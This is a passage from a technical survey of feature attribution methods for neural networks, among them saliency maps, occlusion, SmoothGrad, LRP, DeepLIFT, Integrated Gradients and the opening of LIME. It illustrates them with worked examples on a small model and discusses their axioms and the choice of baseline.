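A second classifier distinguished handwritten twos from eights. For many twos, the vector showed the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an eight. One "two" in the training data was a dash included by mistake, and its vector likewise showed which strokes to add and remove. On unseen digits, the patterns were similar but fainter.

In the largest experiment, on drug discovery, the researchers trained a Gaussian process classifier, which outputs smooth probabilities, to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. They described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and used 2,000 compounds for training and 4,512 for testing. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures tend to make compounds mutagenic and that five others counteract this. Nine of the ten harmful substructures had mostly positive gradients, and all five protective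 ones had negative gradients. When the researchers ranked all the substructures by average gradient, the same nine came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The tenth harmful substructure, at rank 81, occurred in very few compounds, so the model had little chance to learn its effect.

The best argument for explaining predictions one by one came from the results for steroids. Epoxides, a type of ring containing oxygen, usually make a compound mutagenic, and the gradients for the epoxide feature were positive for nearly all other compounds that contained it. For steroids containing it, the gradients were just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, but nobody had given the model that information.

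Checking the explanations against known chemistry tests the model and the explainer together. The experiment showed that the slopes were useful to a chemist, but it could not reveal an error in them, because the gradient of a Gaussian process is exact. A derivative also describes only tiny changes, whereas a chemist would ask what happens when a molecule gains or loses a whole substructure.

### When the vector is zero

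Baehrens and colleagues describe a case in which their method fails. Three clusters of points lie in a row, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the centre of that cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though horizontal position alone determines the class.

In the example model, both derivatives are zero at (2, 0), where the output is 4. The second derivatives there are −2 for x1 and 4 for x2, so moving x1 in either direction lowers the output, and moving x2 in either direction raises it. For such points in general, Baehrens and colleagues suggest computing the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, and finding the direction in which the probability curves most. This identifies the relevant feature but gives it no sign, since increasing or decreasing the feature has the same effect.

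Where the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are also zero, so the remedy fails. This flatness, called saturation, later became the main argument for measuring contributions relative to a baseline.

### Saliency maps

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input numbers, and a single backward pass through a network gives the derivative of its output with respect to each one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used these derivatives to map the pixels that mattered to an image classifier they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique.

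Their justification starts from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to the image I0 it is approximately so:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I0

Here S is the network's score for one class. The saliency of a pixel is the largest absolute value of w among its three colour channels:

saliency = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

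Taking the absolute value discards the sign. For the example model, the gradient (−1, 6) becomes (1, 6), and the map no longer shows that raising x1 lowers the output. Schönhof and colleagues square the derivative instead, giving (1, 36), which also removes the sign and exaggerates the differences. Taking the maximum over the colours loses more information, because a pixel whose red channel raises the score and whose blue channel lowers it gets a single positive number.

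Ignoring the gradient's sign can make sense for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that recognises balls. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, so its gradients would be positive, while those of a dark ball on a bright background would be negative. The sign then depends on whether the ball is lighter or darker than its background, but the viewer usually wants to know where the ball is. The paper found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in its dataset, because a positive gradient there is evidence for the class.

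Unlike Baehrens and colleagues, Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one. A network can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others, and they wanted to concentrate on the class in question. This choice can change the sign of a pixel's importance. If a network has two classes, wolf and dog, and brightening a pixel raises the wolf score by 1 and the dog score by 2, the slope of the wolf score is positive, but the probability of wolf falls.

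To test the maps, Simonyan and colleagues entered a competition to draw boxes around objects in photographs. They took the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30 per cent as samples of the background, then used a standard colour-based program to find the object's outline. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winning entry and 50.0 per cent for their own entry the previous year. Both of those entries were trained with object locations, while the network behind the maps was trained with only class labels. The result is good evidence that high saliency tends to fall on the object, but weaker evidence about what the network relies on, partly because the boxes also depended on the colour program and partly because a classifier may rely on the background.

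### Occlusion

Whether a classifier uses the object or its surroundings was the question that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, set out to answer. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a procedure they described as a sensitivity analysis. The effect of a region is the drop in the output when the square covers it:

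occlusion effect = f(x) − f(x with the covered features replaced)

In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". In another, the strongest feature in an upper layer responded to the lettering on a car, but the classification depended most on a wheel. A unit deep in the network can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the prediction.

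Occlusion is the one-at-a-time design from sensitivity analysis with a large step, or a finite difference. It needs no access to the network's internals, but it needs one run for each position of the occluding square. A grid of 20 by 20 positions takes 401 runs, including one for the original image, while a saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass.

Replacing each feature of the example model with zero in turn gives f(0, 1) = 0 and f(3, 0) = 3, so the occlusion effects are (6 − 0, 6 − 3) = (6, 3). The effect of x1 is positive, although its derivative is −1, because occlusion measures the net change in output between x1 = 0 and x1 = 3 rather than the slope at 3. With x2 at 1, the output rises from 0 to a peak of 6.25 at x1 = 2.5, then falls to 6 at x1 = 3.

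The two effects add up to 9, which is 3 more than the output. The term x1·x2² is worth 3 units, and it disappears whichever feature becomes zero, so occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion can also undercount. If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough for the network to predict "dog", covering one at a time hardly changes the output, so neither appears important. Štrumbelj and Kononenko responded to such problems in 2008 by comparing predictions for every possible subset of features.

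Occlusion effects also depend on the replacement value. Replacing each feature with the middle of its range, 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, gives effects of (0, 0), because f(2, 1) is also 6 and x2 is already 1. Averaging the predictions over the same ranges, as Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko would, gives (4/3, −1). Zero has been a popular replacement value for tabular data. *A novel method for examination of the variable contribution* describes setting each input of a network to zero in turn and using a separate linear regression to find the direction of the effect.

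For images, grey is not strictly neutral. A grey square has its own edges and shape, and few training photographs contain one, so the square itself may cause some of the change in output. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues (2014) filled the patch with random pixels instead. Random pixels are no more natural than uniform grey.

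### Why raw gradients look noisy

Saliency maps made from plain gradients tend to be noisy. Bright pixels cluster roughly around the object, but many others are scattered across the image with no visible pattern. A few pixels also have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that the map could be almost entirely black unless these values were capped.

They considered two explanations for the scattered pixels in the map. The pixels might really matter to the network, or the derivatives might fluctuate so sharply over tiny distances that the value at any single point means little, which was the explanation they favoured. As evidence, they took one photograph and gradually added random noise too faint to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal.

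ReLU units make such jumps possible. In the small network above, moving x1 from 0.49 to 0.51 while x2 stays at 1 switches on the second hidden unit, and the gradient jumps from (2, 1) to (0, 2) even though the output barely changes. A large network has many units that can switch on or off like this, and ordinary training improves its outputs without requiring its gradient to change smoothly.

Two networks can make nearly identical predictions and have gradients with different signs. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but changes its slope with respect to x1 by up to 10. This undermines an argument for the older methods. Pizarroso and colleagues repeat the claim that derivatives will be the same however a network was trained, provided that it predicts accurately enough.

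### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n)·Σ ∇f(x + εj), for j = 1 to n

Each εj is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each copy and feature. For photographs, they recommended a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and found little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. Baehrens and colleagues had proposed a similar method in an appendix, averaging the gradients inside a small cube around the input to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data.

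With enough copies, the average equals the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the average of f over the surrounding noise. SmoothGrad is therefore an exact account of a slightly different function. How different it is depends on σ, as the example model shows. For a noisy copy (3 + ε1, 1 + ε2), the two derivatives are

∂f/∂x1 = 4 − 2·(3 + ε1) + (1 + ε2)²

∂f/∂x2 = 2·(3 + ε1)·(1 + ε2)

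The noise averages to zero, but its square averages to σ². The result is

SmoothGrad = (−1 + σ², 6)

The value for x1 is −0.75 when σ is 0.5, zero when σ is 1 and +3 when σ is 2, so its sign flips once σ exceeds 1. The extra σ² comes entirely from the noise in x2, which changes the sign of x1's value because the two features interact.

Noise at the recommended level would not flip this sign. If x2 ranges from 0 to 2, then 20 per cent of its range is 0.4, and the value for x1 is −0.84. Applying the same σ to every feature is harmless for pixels, which share one scale, but risky for a table with both ages and incomes. Chance can also flip the sign. When σ is 0.8 for both features, the true average for x1 is −0.36, but roughly one run in seven with 50 copies will give a positive number.

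Some noisy copies are also impossible inputs. If a pixel is black, half of its copies will be darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples, and puts the proportion at up to 12.6 per cent in one experiment. It adapts the sampling so that fewer copies leave the valid range. Other variants include NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, which *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups with SmoothGrad as methods that add noise to reduce it.

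In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) still use the gradient as their standard example of a post-hoc explanation. It is hard to establish whether smoothing makes the gradient a better explanation. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare theirs with, so they inspected 200 random images by eye. They found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, and the highlights were more often confined to the object. They acknowledged that the improvement might have some other cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Viewers also expect to see a tidy outline of a gazelle whether or not the network uses it, and from 2018 researchers began to test maps by randomising a network's weights and seeing whether the maps changed.

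## From 2015: contributions measured from a baseline

Suppose a network gives a photograph a high score for "car". The gradient identifies the pixels that would raise or lower that score if changed slightly. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) objected that the gradient does not explain the score the photograph already has. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) made the same point, arguing that gradients show which changes would make the photograph look more or less like a car, but not why the network sees a car in it to begin with.

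Montavon and colleagues note that the squared derivatives at a point add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is there. For the example model at (3, 1), the total is 1 + 36 = 37, although the output is only 6.

### Saturation

The objection is strongest where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

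f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad barely helps, because with noise of standard deviation 0.4, few noisy copies of x fall below 1, where the slope is positive, and the average slope is about 0.006.

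Occlusion gets this case right, because f(2) − f(0) = 1, but it fails when either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output, as with the photograph of two dogs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network equivalent to 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) the output is 1, but the occlusion effects and the derivatives are all zero.

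### Input×Gradient

The simplest way to turn slopes into contributions is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line (or a flat plane) through the explained point. Using the slopes at x to estimate the output at an all-zero baseline gives

f(0) ≈ f(x) + Σ (0 − xi)·∂f/∂xi

which rearranges to

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ xi·∂f/∂xi

Each term on the right is one feature's Input×Gradient. For the example model, the terms are 3 × (−1) = −3 and 1 × 6 = 6. They add up to 3, half the true difference of 6, because the expansion extends the slopes at (3, 1) back to (0, 0).

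For a product of powers, the Input×Gradient values add up to the product's value times its number of factors. In the example model, 4·x1 has one factor and counts correctly as 12. The term −x1² has two factors and counts as −18 instead of −9, while x1·x2² has three and counts as 9 instead of 3. The total is 12 − 18 + 9 = 3.

Input×Gradient is exact for ReLU networks without biases. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Without biases, doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and Montavon and colleagues show that the Input×Gradient values then add up to the prediction. The saturated network above has biases (the two 1s in its formula), and Input×Gradient gives x a contribution of 2 × 0 = 0.

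According to Ancona and colleagues, researchers first proposed the multiplication to make the maps sharper. They warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, since multiplying a noisy gradient by an image makes the image visible in the map.

Input×Gradient always gives a feature whose value is zero an attribution of zero, a fault that Mamalakis and colleagues call "ignorance to zero input". This matters when the absence of something is evidence, as in Samek and colleagues' example of a handwritten 3, where the missing stroke on the left helps to show that the digit is not an 8. If black pixels have the value zero, the pixels in that gap get an attribution of zero.

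### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divided the prediction by working backwards through the network. Their method, LRP, starts with the output as a quantity called relevance and passes it from layer to layer without changing the total. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it. In the basic rule, each unit shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it:

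relevance passed from unit k to input i = Rk·(ai·wik) / Σh (ah·whk)

Here Rk is the relevance of unit k, ai is the value of input i, and wik is the weight between them. The small network from the previous section shows the steps. Its hidden units are h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2), and its output is h1 − h2. At (1, 1), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and the output is 2.

1. The output has a relevance of 2. It received +3 from h1 and −1 from h2, a total of 2, so h1 gets 2 × 3/2 = 3 and h2 gets 2 × (−1)/2 = −1.
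2. Unit h1 received 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so it passes back 2 and 1.
3. Unit h2 received 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, a total of 1. Its relevance of −1 becomes −2 for x1 and +1 for x2.

The totals are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. Part of x2's positive relevance arises because x2 keeps h2 low, and h2 lowers the output.

Keeping the total constant does not determine how to share it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. For example, sharing the output's relevance by absolute size would give 1.5 to h1 and 0.5 to h2. These shares add up to 2, but h2's share is positive even though h2 lowers the output. Bach and colleagues considered such a rule unrealistic for many classification problems because it gives every feature the same sign as the prediction.

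The basic rule becomes unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. For example, a unit with relevance 1 that receives +10 and −9.9 would pass back +100 and −99. One remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator but loses some relevance. Another, called α1β0, passes relevance only to inputs that contributed positively. In the small network, α1β0 sends all of the output's relevance to h1, which passes 4/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2, whereas the basic rule gave x1 nothing.

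LRP's α1β0 rule assigns no negative relevance when the prediction is positive. Montavon and colleagues nevertheless recommended it as the default for hidden layers, and suggested α2β1 for users who need negative relevance. Ancona and colleagues objected that the inputs in the tasks they tested do contain negative evidence. A reader who sees an LRP map with no negative pixels therefore needs to know which rule produced it.

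Samek and colleagues tested LRP by altering image regions in the order each heatmap ranked them and recording how the network's score changed. On three large photograph collections, LRP did better than gradients and deconvolution, another method that works backwards through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted this kind of test because a score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike anything the network was trained on.

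### When LRP is Input×Gradient

The LRP result for the small network, (0, 2), is also its Input×Gradient, because the gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 2) and both inputs are 1. This agreement follows from the algebra. Suppose the relevance of each unit in one layer equals its activation times its derivative, Rk = ak·∂f/∂ak. An active ReLU returns its weighted sum unchanged, so ak cancels with the denominator of the LRP rule. What remains is

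Ri = ai·Σk wik·∂f/∂ak = ai·∂f/∂ai

by the chain rule. The relationship therefore holds in the layer below, and so on down to the inputs. Inactive units have no relevance and no slope.

Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence for networks whose activation functions are all ReLUs, and credit earlier proofs to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and other work. The equivalence requires LRP's basic rule, with biases counted in the denominator and no stabilising ε. Under those conditions LRP fails on saturated inputs just as the gradient does, and the input at x = 2 again gets zero.

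Other activation functions break the equivalence, sometimes badly. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, equals 0.5 when its input is zero. When the input is 0.01, its slope is about 0.25, but LRP uses the ratio of output to input, which is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) classes Input×Gradient and LRP as implicit-baseline methods because the method itself fixes any baseline. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, both published in 2017, let the user choose the baseline.

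### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, runs the network on a reference input and on the explained input, then compares every unit's activation in the two runs. For a unit with one input z and output y, it replaces the slope with a ratio of differences, called a multiplier:

multiplier = (y − y_ref) / (z − z_ref)

Multipliers combine backwards through the network as derivatives do in the chain rule. A feature's contribution is its overall multiplier times its difference from the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues call this way of handling an activation function the Rescale rule.

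For the saturated network, let the reference be x = 0 and the explained input x = 2. The ReLU's input, 1 − x, falls from 1 to −1, and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. Two minus signs elsewhere in the formula cancel, so the contribution of x is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole rise in the network's output. In the version with two saturating inputs, each contributes 1/2.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in contributions when an input changes slightly. For the unit max(0, x − 10), Input×Gradient gives x a contribution of 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, where the output is only 0.01 and the bias receives −10. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives x a contribution of 0 at x = 9.99 and 0.01 at x = 10.01.

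When features interact, the Rescale rule can give all the credit to one of them. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), compared with (0, 0), it credits only x1. A small change in x2 at that point has no effect, but setting x2 to 0 would make the output 0. Shrikumar and colleagues considered crediting only x1 misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum, and devised another rule, RevealCancel, that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and note that their own method also credits only x1, while Shapley values give each input half. They thought that preferring one answer was "somewhat subjective".

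A more serious difficulty is that two networks can compute the same function and get different DeepLIFT results. The following formulas agree for all non-negative inputs:

max(0, x1 − 1 − x2)

max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − x2)

Both formulas equal 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). With the Rescale rule, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first formula and (2, −1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that explanations should not depend on which formula is used, since training could produce either one by chance.

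DeepLIFT's finite steps also handle multiplication poorly. Ancona and colleagues show this with the function max(0, x1 − 1)·max(0, x2). At (2, 1) the output is 1, but their version of DeepLIFT gives each input a contribution of 1 from a zero reference, for a total of 2. They found that the method broke down on recurrent networks, which multiply signals. The example model also contains a product, so the Rescale rule alone doesn't guarantee completeness for it.

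### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to keep the gradient's independence from the network's wiring and still take account of the whole distance from a baseline. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGi = (xi − x′i)·∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

The point on the line is the baseline at α = 0 and the explained input at α = 1. Each short step along the line changes the output by the sum of each feature's slope times the distance that feature moves. Integrated Gradients keeps a separate running total of these products for each feature. The totals must add up to the full change in output, so the method satisfies completeness.

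For the example model, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, α). The calculation is

∂f/∂x1 = 4 − 6α + α², whose average is 4 − 3 + 1/3 = 4/3

∂f/∂x2 = 6α², whose average is 2

Multiplying by the distances, 3 and 1, gives contributions of (4, 2), which add up to 6. The slope for x1 is positive for about the first three quarters of the line and then turns negative. Input×Gradient uses only the slope at the end, so it gives x1 a contribution of −3.

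A large network has no convenient formula to integrate, so software replaces the integral with the average gradient at m evenly spaced points:

IGi ≈ (xi − x′i)·(1/m)·Σ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + (k/m)·(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With a zero baseline and a single step, this is Input×Gradient.

| Steps | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 3.75 | 4.13 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 2.31 | 5.57 |
| 50 | 3.85 | 2.06 | 5.91 |
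| Exact | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the contributions add up to the right total and using more steps if they don't. This check can miss errors in individual features, because they can cancel in the sum. Using the midpoint of each interval instead of its end is often more accurate, and in the example it brings the sum to 5.99 with ten steps.

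The method sometimes exposed faults in the models the researchers applied it to. A network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical contributions despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to find a flaw in the network's architecture.

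### The axioms and their origin in economics

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method mainly by axioms, properties they thought any good explainer should have. They had found that they could not use experiments to distinguish a bad explainer from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. The table lists the main axioms, including two that later papers emphasised.

| Axiom | Requirement |
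|---|---|
| Completeness | Contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline output |
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero number |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs everywhere get identical explanations |
| Linearity | The explanation of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their explanations |
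| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal numbers |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units or zero point leaves its contribution unchanged |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If moving features towards their actual values never lowers the output, no contribution is negative |

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that linearity suits ensembles, whose output is a weighted sum of several models' votes. Affine scale invariance matters for quantities such as temperature. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each degree Celsius and the input is 10 °C. Input×Gradient gives 20. After conversion to Fahrenheit, the input is 50 °F and the slope is about 1.11, so Input×Gradient gives about 56. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 °C, or 32 °F, gives 20 on both scales.

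Integrated Gradients uses a formula that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Economists use it to divide the cost of a project among its participants. In that setting, the function is the total cost, the inputs are the amounts the participants demand, and the baseline is zero. Each participant pays the amount it demanded times the average marginal cost of its demand as all the demands grow in proportion from zero to their final size. If two participants demand 3 and 1 units and the cost is the square of the total demand, the project costs 16 and they pay 12 and 4.

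### What the uniqueness results assume

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that their method was unique. They stated that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together. They added that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) review counterexamples to both claims and give corrected versions.

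An average of several path methods also satisfies the four axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues had noted for Shapley values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add non-decreasing positivity and show that, on smooth functions, the methods satisfying all five axioms are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

The claim about symmetry fails because the axiom applies only to features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A path could run straight in those cases and curve in all the others. Affine scale invariance rules this out by allowing every problem to be rescaled so that each feature goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry then applies to every pair of features, leaving only the straight line. The theorem still assumes a single path, which excludes Shapley values.

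Other theorems replace that assumption with a different one. One assumes proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, their contributions from a zero baseline must be proportional to their values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that this assumption seems more natural for investors pooling money than for the features of a model.

Another theorem requires each product of powers to be divided among its features in proportion to their exponents. In the example model, x1·x2² equals 3, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 2. The remaining terms, 12 and −9, belong entirely to x1, which brings the totals to 4 for x1 and 2 for x2 without integration. For x1^100·x2, with a zero baseline and both features equal to 2, the rule gives x1 100/101 of the output, whereas Shapley values give it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the unequal split fairer, but setting either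 feature to zero removes the entire product, which is a reason to split it equally.

These theorems show which method a user must adopt after accepting a particular list of axioms, but not that the list is right for a given purpose. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. The integral is also undefined for some inputs. For max(x1, x2), for example, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) follows the points where x1 = x2, and the derivatives do not exist there.

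### Choosing the baseline

None of the axioms selects a baseline. For example, the function f = x1·x2 has output 1 at (1, 1). On the straight path from the baseline (0, 0), both slopes rise from 0 to 1, so each feature gets 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), x1 does not change and gets 0, while x2 gets 1. The output is 0 at both baselines and the contributions sum to 1 in both cases, as completeness requires, but x1 appears irrelevant in the second explanation.

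Changing the baseline can also reverse a contribution's sign, as it did for the refused applicant's income. In the example model, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the contributions from (4, 2) to (−2/3, 8/3).

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces an output near zero and conveys "a complete absence of signal", such as a black image. The first condition alone is not enough to choose a baseline because, as the product example shows, several can produce a zero output. A black baseline is a poor choice when the object is black, because pixels that match the baseline get a contribution of zero. For text they use vectors of zeros, which correspond to no actual word. They justify this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

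Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Shuffling changes only the order of the letters, so the contributions show what the order adds. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) likewise treats each baseline as an implicit assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

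The choice of baseline has a large effect in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 photographs using DiffID, a score that is high when the network's output rises quickly as the top-ranked pixels are restored and falls quickly as they are deleted. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. DiffID itself also depends on a baseline, because each deleted pixel needs a replacement value.

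### Averages and other paths

A common remedy is to average attributions over many baselines. Expected Gradients does this with Integrated Gradients, drawing the baselines from a reference distribution, usually the training data. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), averaging over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) with equal weight gives attributions of (1/4, 3/4). The result no longer depends on a single baseline, but the user must still choose the distribution.

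Averaging also takes more computation. With 50 steps and 200 baselines, a direct calculation needs 10,000 gradients for one prediction, instead of the 50 needed for a single baseline. Sampling one random point on the line from each baseline reduces this to 200 but makes the result noisier. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls Expected Gradients computationally demanding and proposes a more efficient alternative that samples along the path. *FRInGe* (2026) lists other approaches, including sets of baselines that imitate the feature combinations used for Shapley values.

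Other remedies change the path. For x1·x2, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x1 first and x2 second gives attributions of (0, 1), while the opposite order gives (1, 0), so attributions depend on the path as well as the starting point. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, 2020) uses a path that starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it. This avoids choosing a separate baseline, though the attributions are still relative to the blurred image.

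*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) adapts the path to the model by changing the least important features first. In an image of a flower pot, this reduced the noise outside the pot. Because the path depends on the model, the method is no longer linear, so the explanation of an ensemble may differ from the weighted sum of its members' explanations.

In the test on 500 photographs, the guided path's scores ranged from 0.254 to 0.332 across the three baselines, varying less than the straight line's. The spectral path, which proceeds from coarse to fine detail, had the smallest range, from 0.314 to 0.345. A stable score means the maps rank pixels about equally well from each baseline, though individual contributions may still differ.

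### Language models

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a vector of numbers. An explainer can calculate each number's contribution and add up the contributions to get one signed number per token. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017 for a translation network and found, for example, that the German "morgen" depended mostly on the English "morning".

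Current language models are mostly Transformers, whose central operation, attention, combines information from different tokens. For each token it computes a weighted sum:

attention output = Σj Aj·vj

Here vj is a vector carrying information from token j, and Aj is the weight the model gives it. The weights also depend on the tokens, so attention multiplies two quantities that depend on the input. Input×Gradient credits the full product to each factor, so it counts the product twice. One version of LRP avoids this by treating the weights as constants on the backward pass. All the relevance then goes through the vectors, and a token gets no credit for its influence on the weights. Another version divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors.

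The remaining layers are easier. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that Input×Gradient reproduces the basic LRP rule in linear layers. Input×Gradient also avoids the rule's division, so it needs no stabilising ε, whose arbitrary size can distort the result.

Researchers also apply the idea to activations inside a language model. They might run it on two prompts that differ in one name, then ask how the output for the first prompt would change if one activation took its value from the second. Making each replacement separately requires a new run for every activation. A gradient gives a quick estimate:

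change in output ≈ (a′ − a)·∂f/∂a

where a is the original activation and a′ is its replacement. One run on each prompt and a single backward pass provide estimates for all the activations at once.

The estimate has the same weakness as Input×Gradient. If x1 in the example model were such an activation, replacing 3 with 0 while x2 stayed at 1 would lower the output by 6, but the estimate is (0 − 3) × (−1) = +3, which has the wrong sign. Averaging the slope between the two values, as Integrated Gradients does, gives the correct −6 but needs a backward pass for every point in the average. The single-gradient estimate is therefore best used to shortlist activations, whose effects researchers can then measure by actually replacing them.

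## From 2016: LIME fits a linear model around one input

Gradient methods need an informative gradient and access to the model's internals. The output of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Other models are available only through an online service that returns predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which handles both cases because it uses only the model's outputs. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model, called a surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

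Since the 1980s, sensitivity analysts had fitted linear formulas to sampled runs over the whole range of the inputs. LIME fits the same kind of formula in a small region around one input. The choice of region can change the fitted slopes. In the example model, narrowing the range of x1 changed the sign of its slope.

### Switching features on and off

A single pixel means little to a reader, so LIME describes the input with simplified features that are either on or off. For text, each feature is a word, and switching it off deletes the word. For images, each feature is a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and switching it off turns the patch grey. The procedure has five steps:

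1. Draw many random on-off vectors z′, each with some of the input's features switched off.
2. Turn each vector back into a real text or image z, and run the model to get f(z).
3. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance D from the original.
4. Choose K features with the Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets small coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear model g to those K features by weighted least squares, and report its coefficients.

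In symbols, the explanation is the g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πx(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

The weight is πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is here infinite if g uses more than K features and zero otherwise. Steps 4 and 5 only approximate the minimum, because trying every set of K features would take too long.

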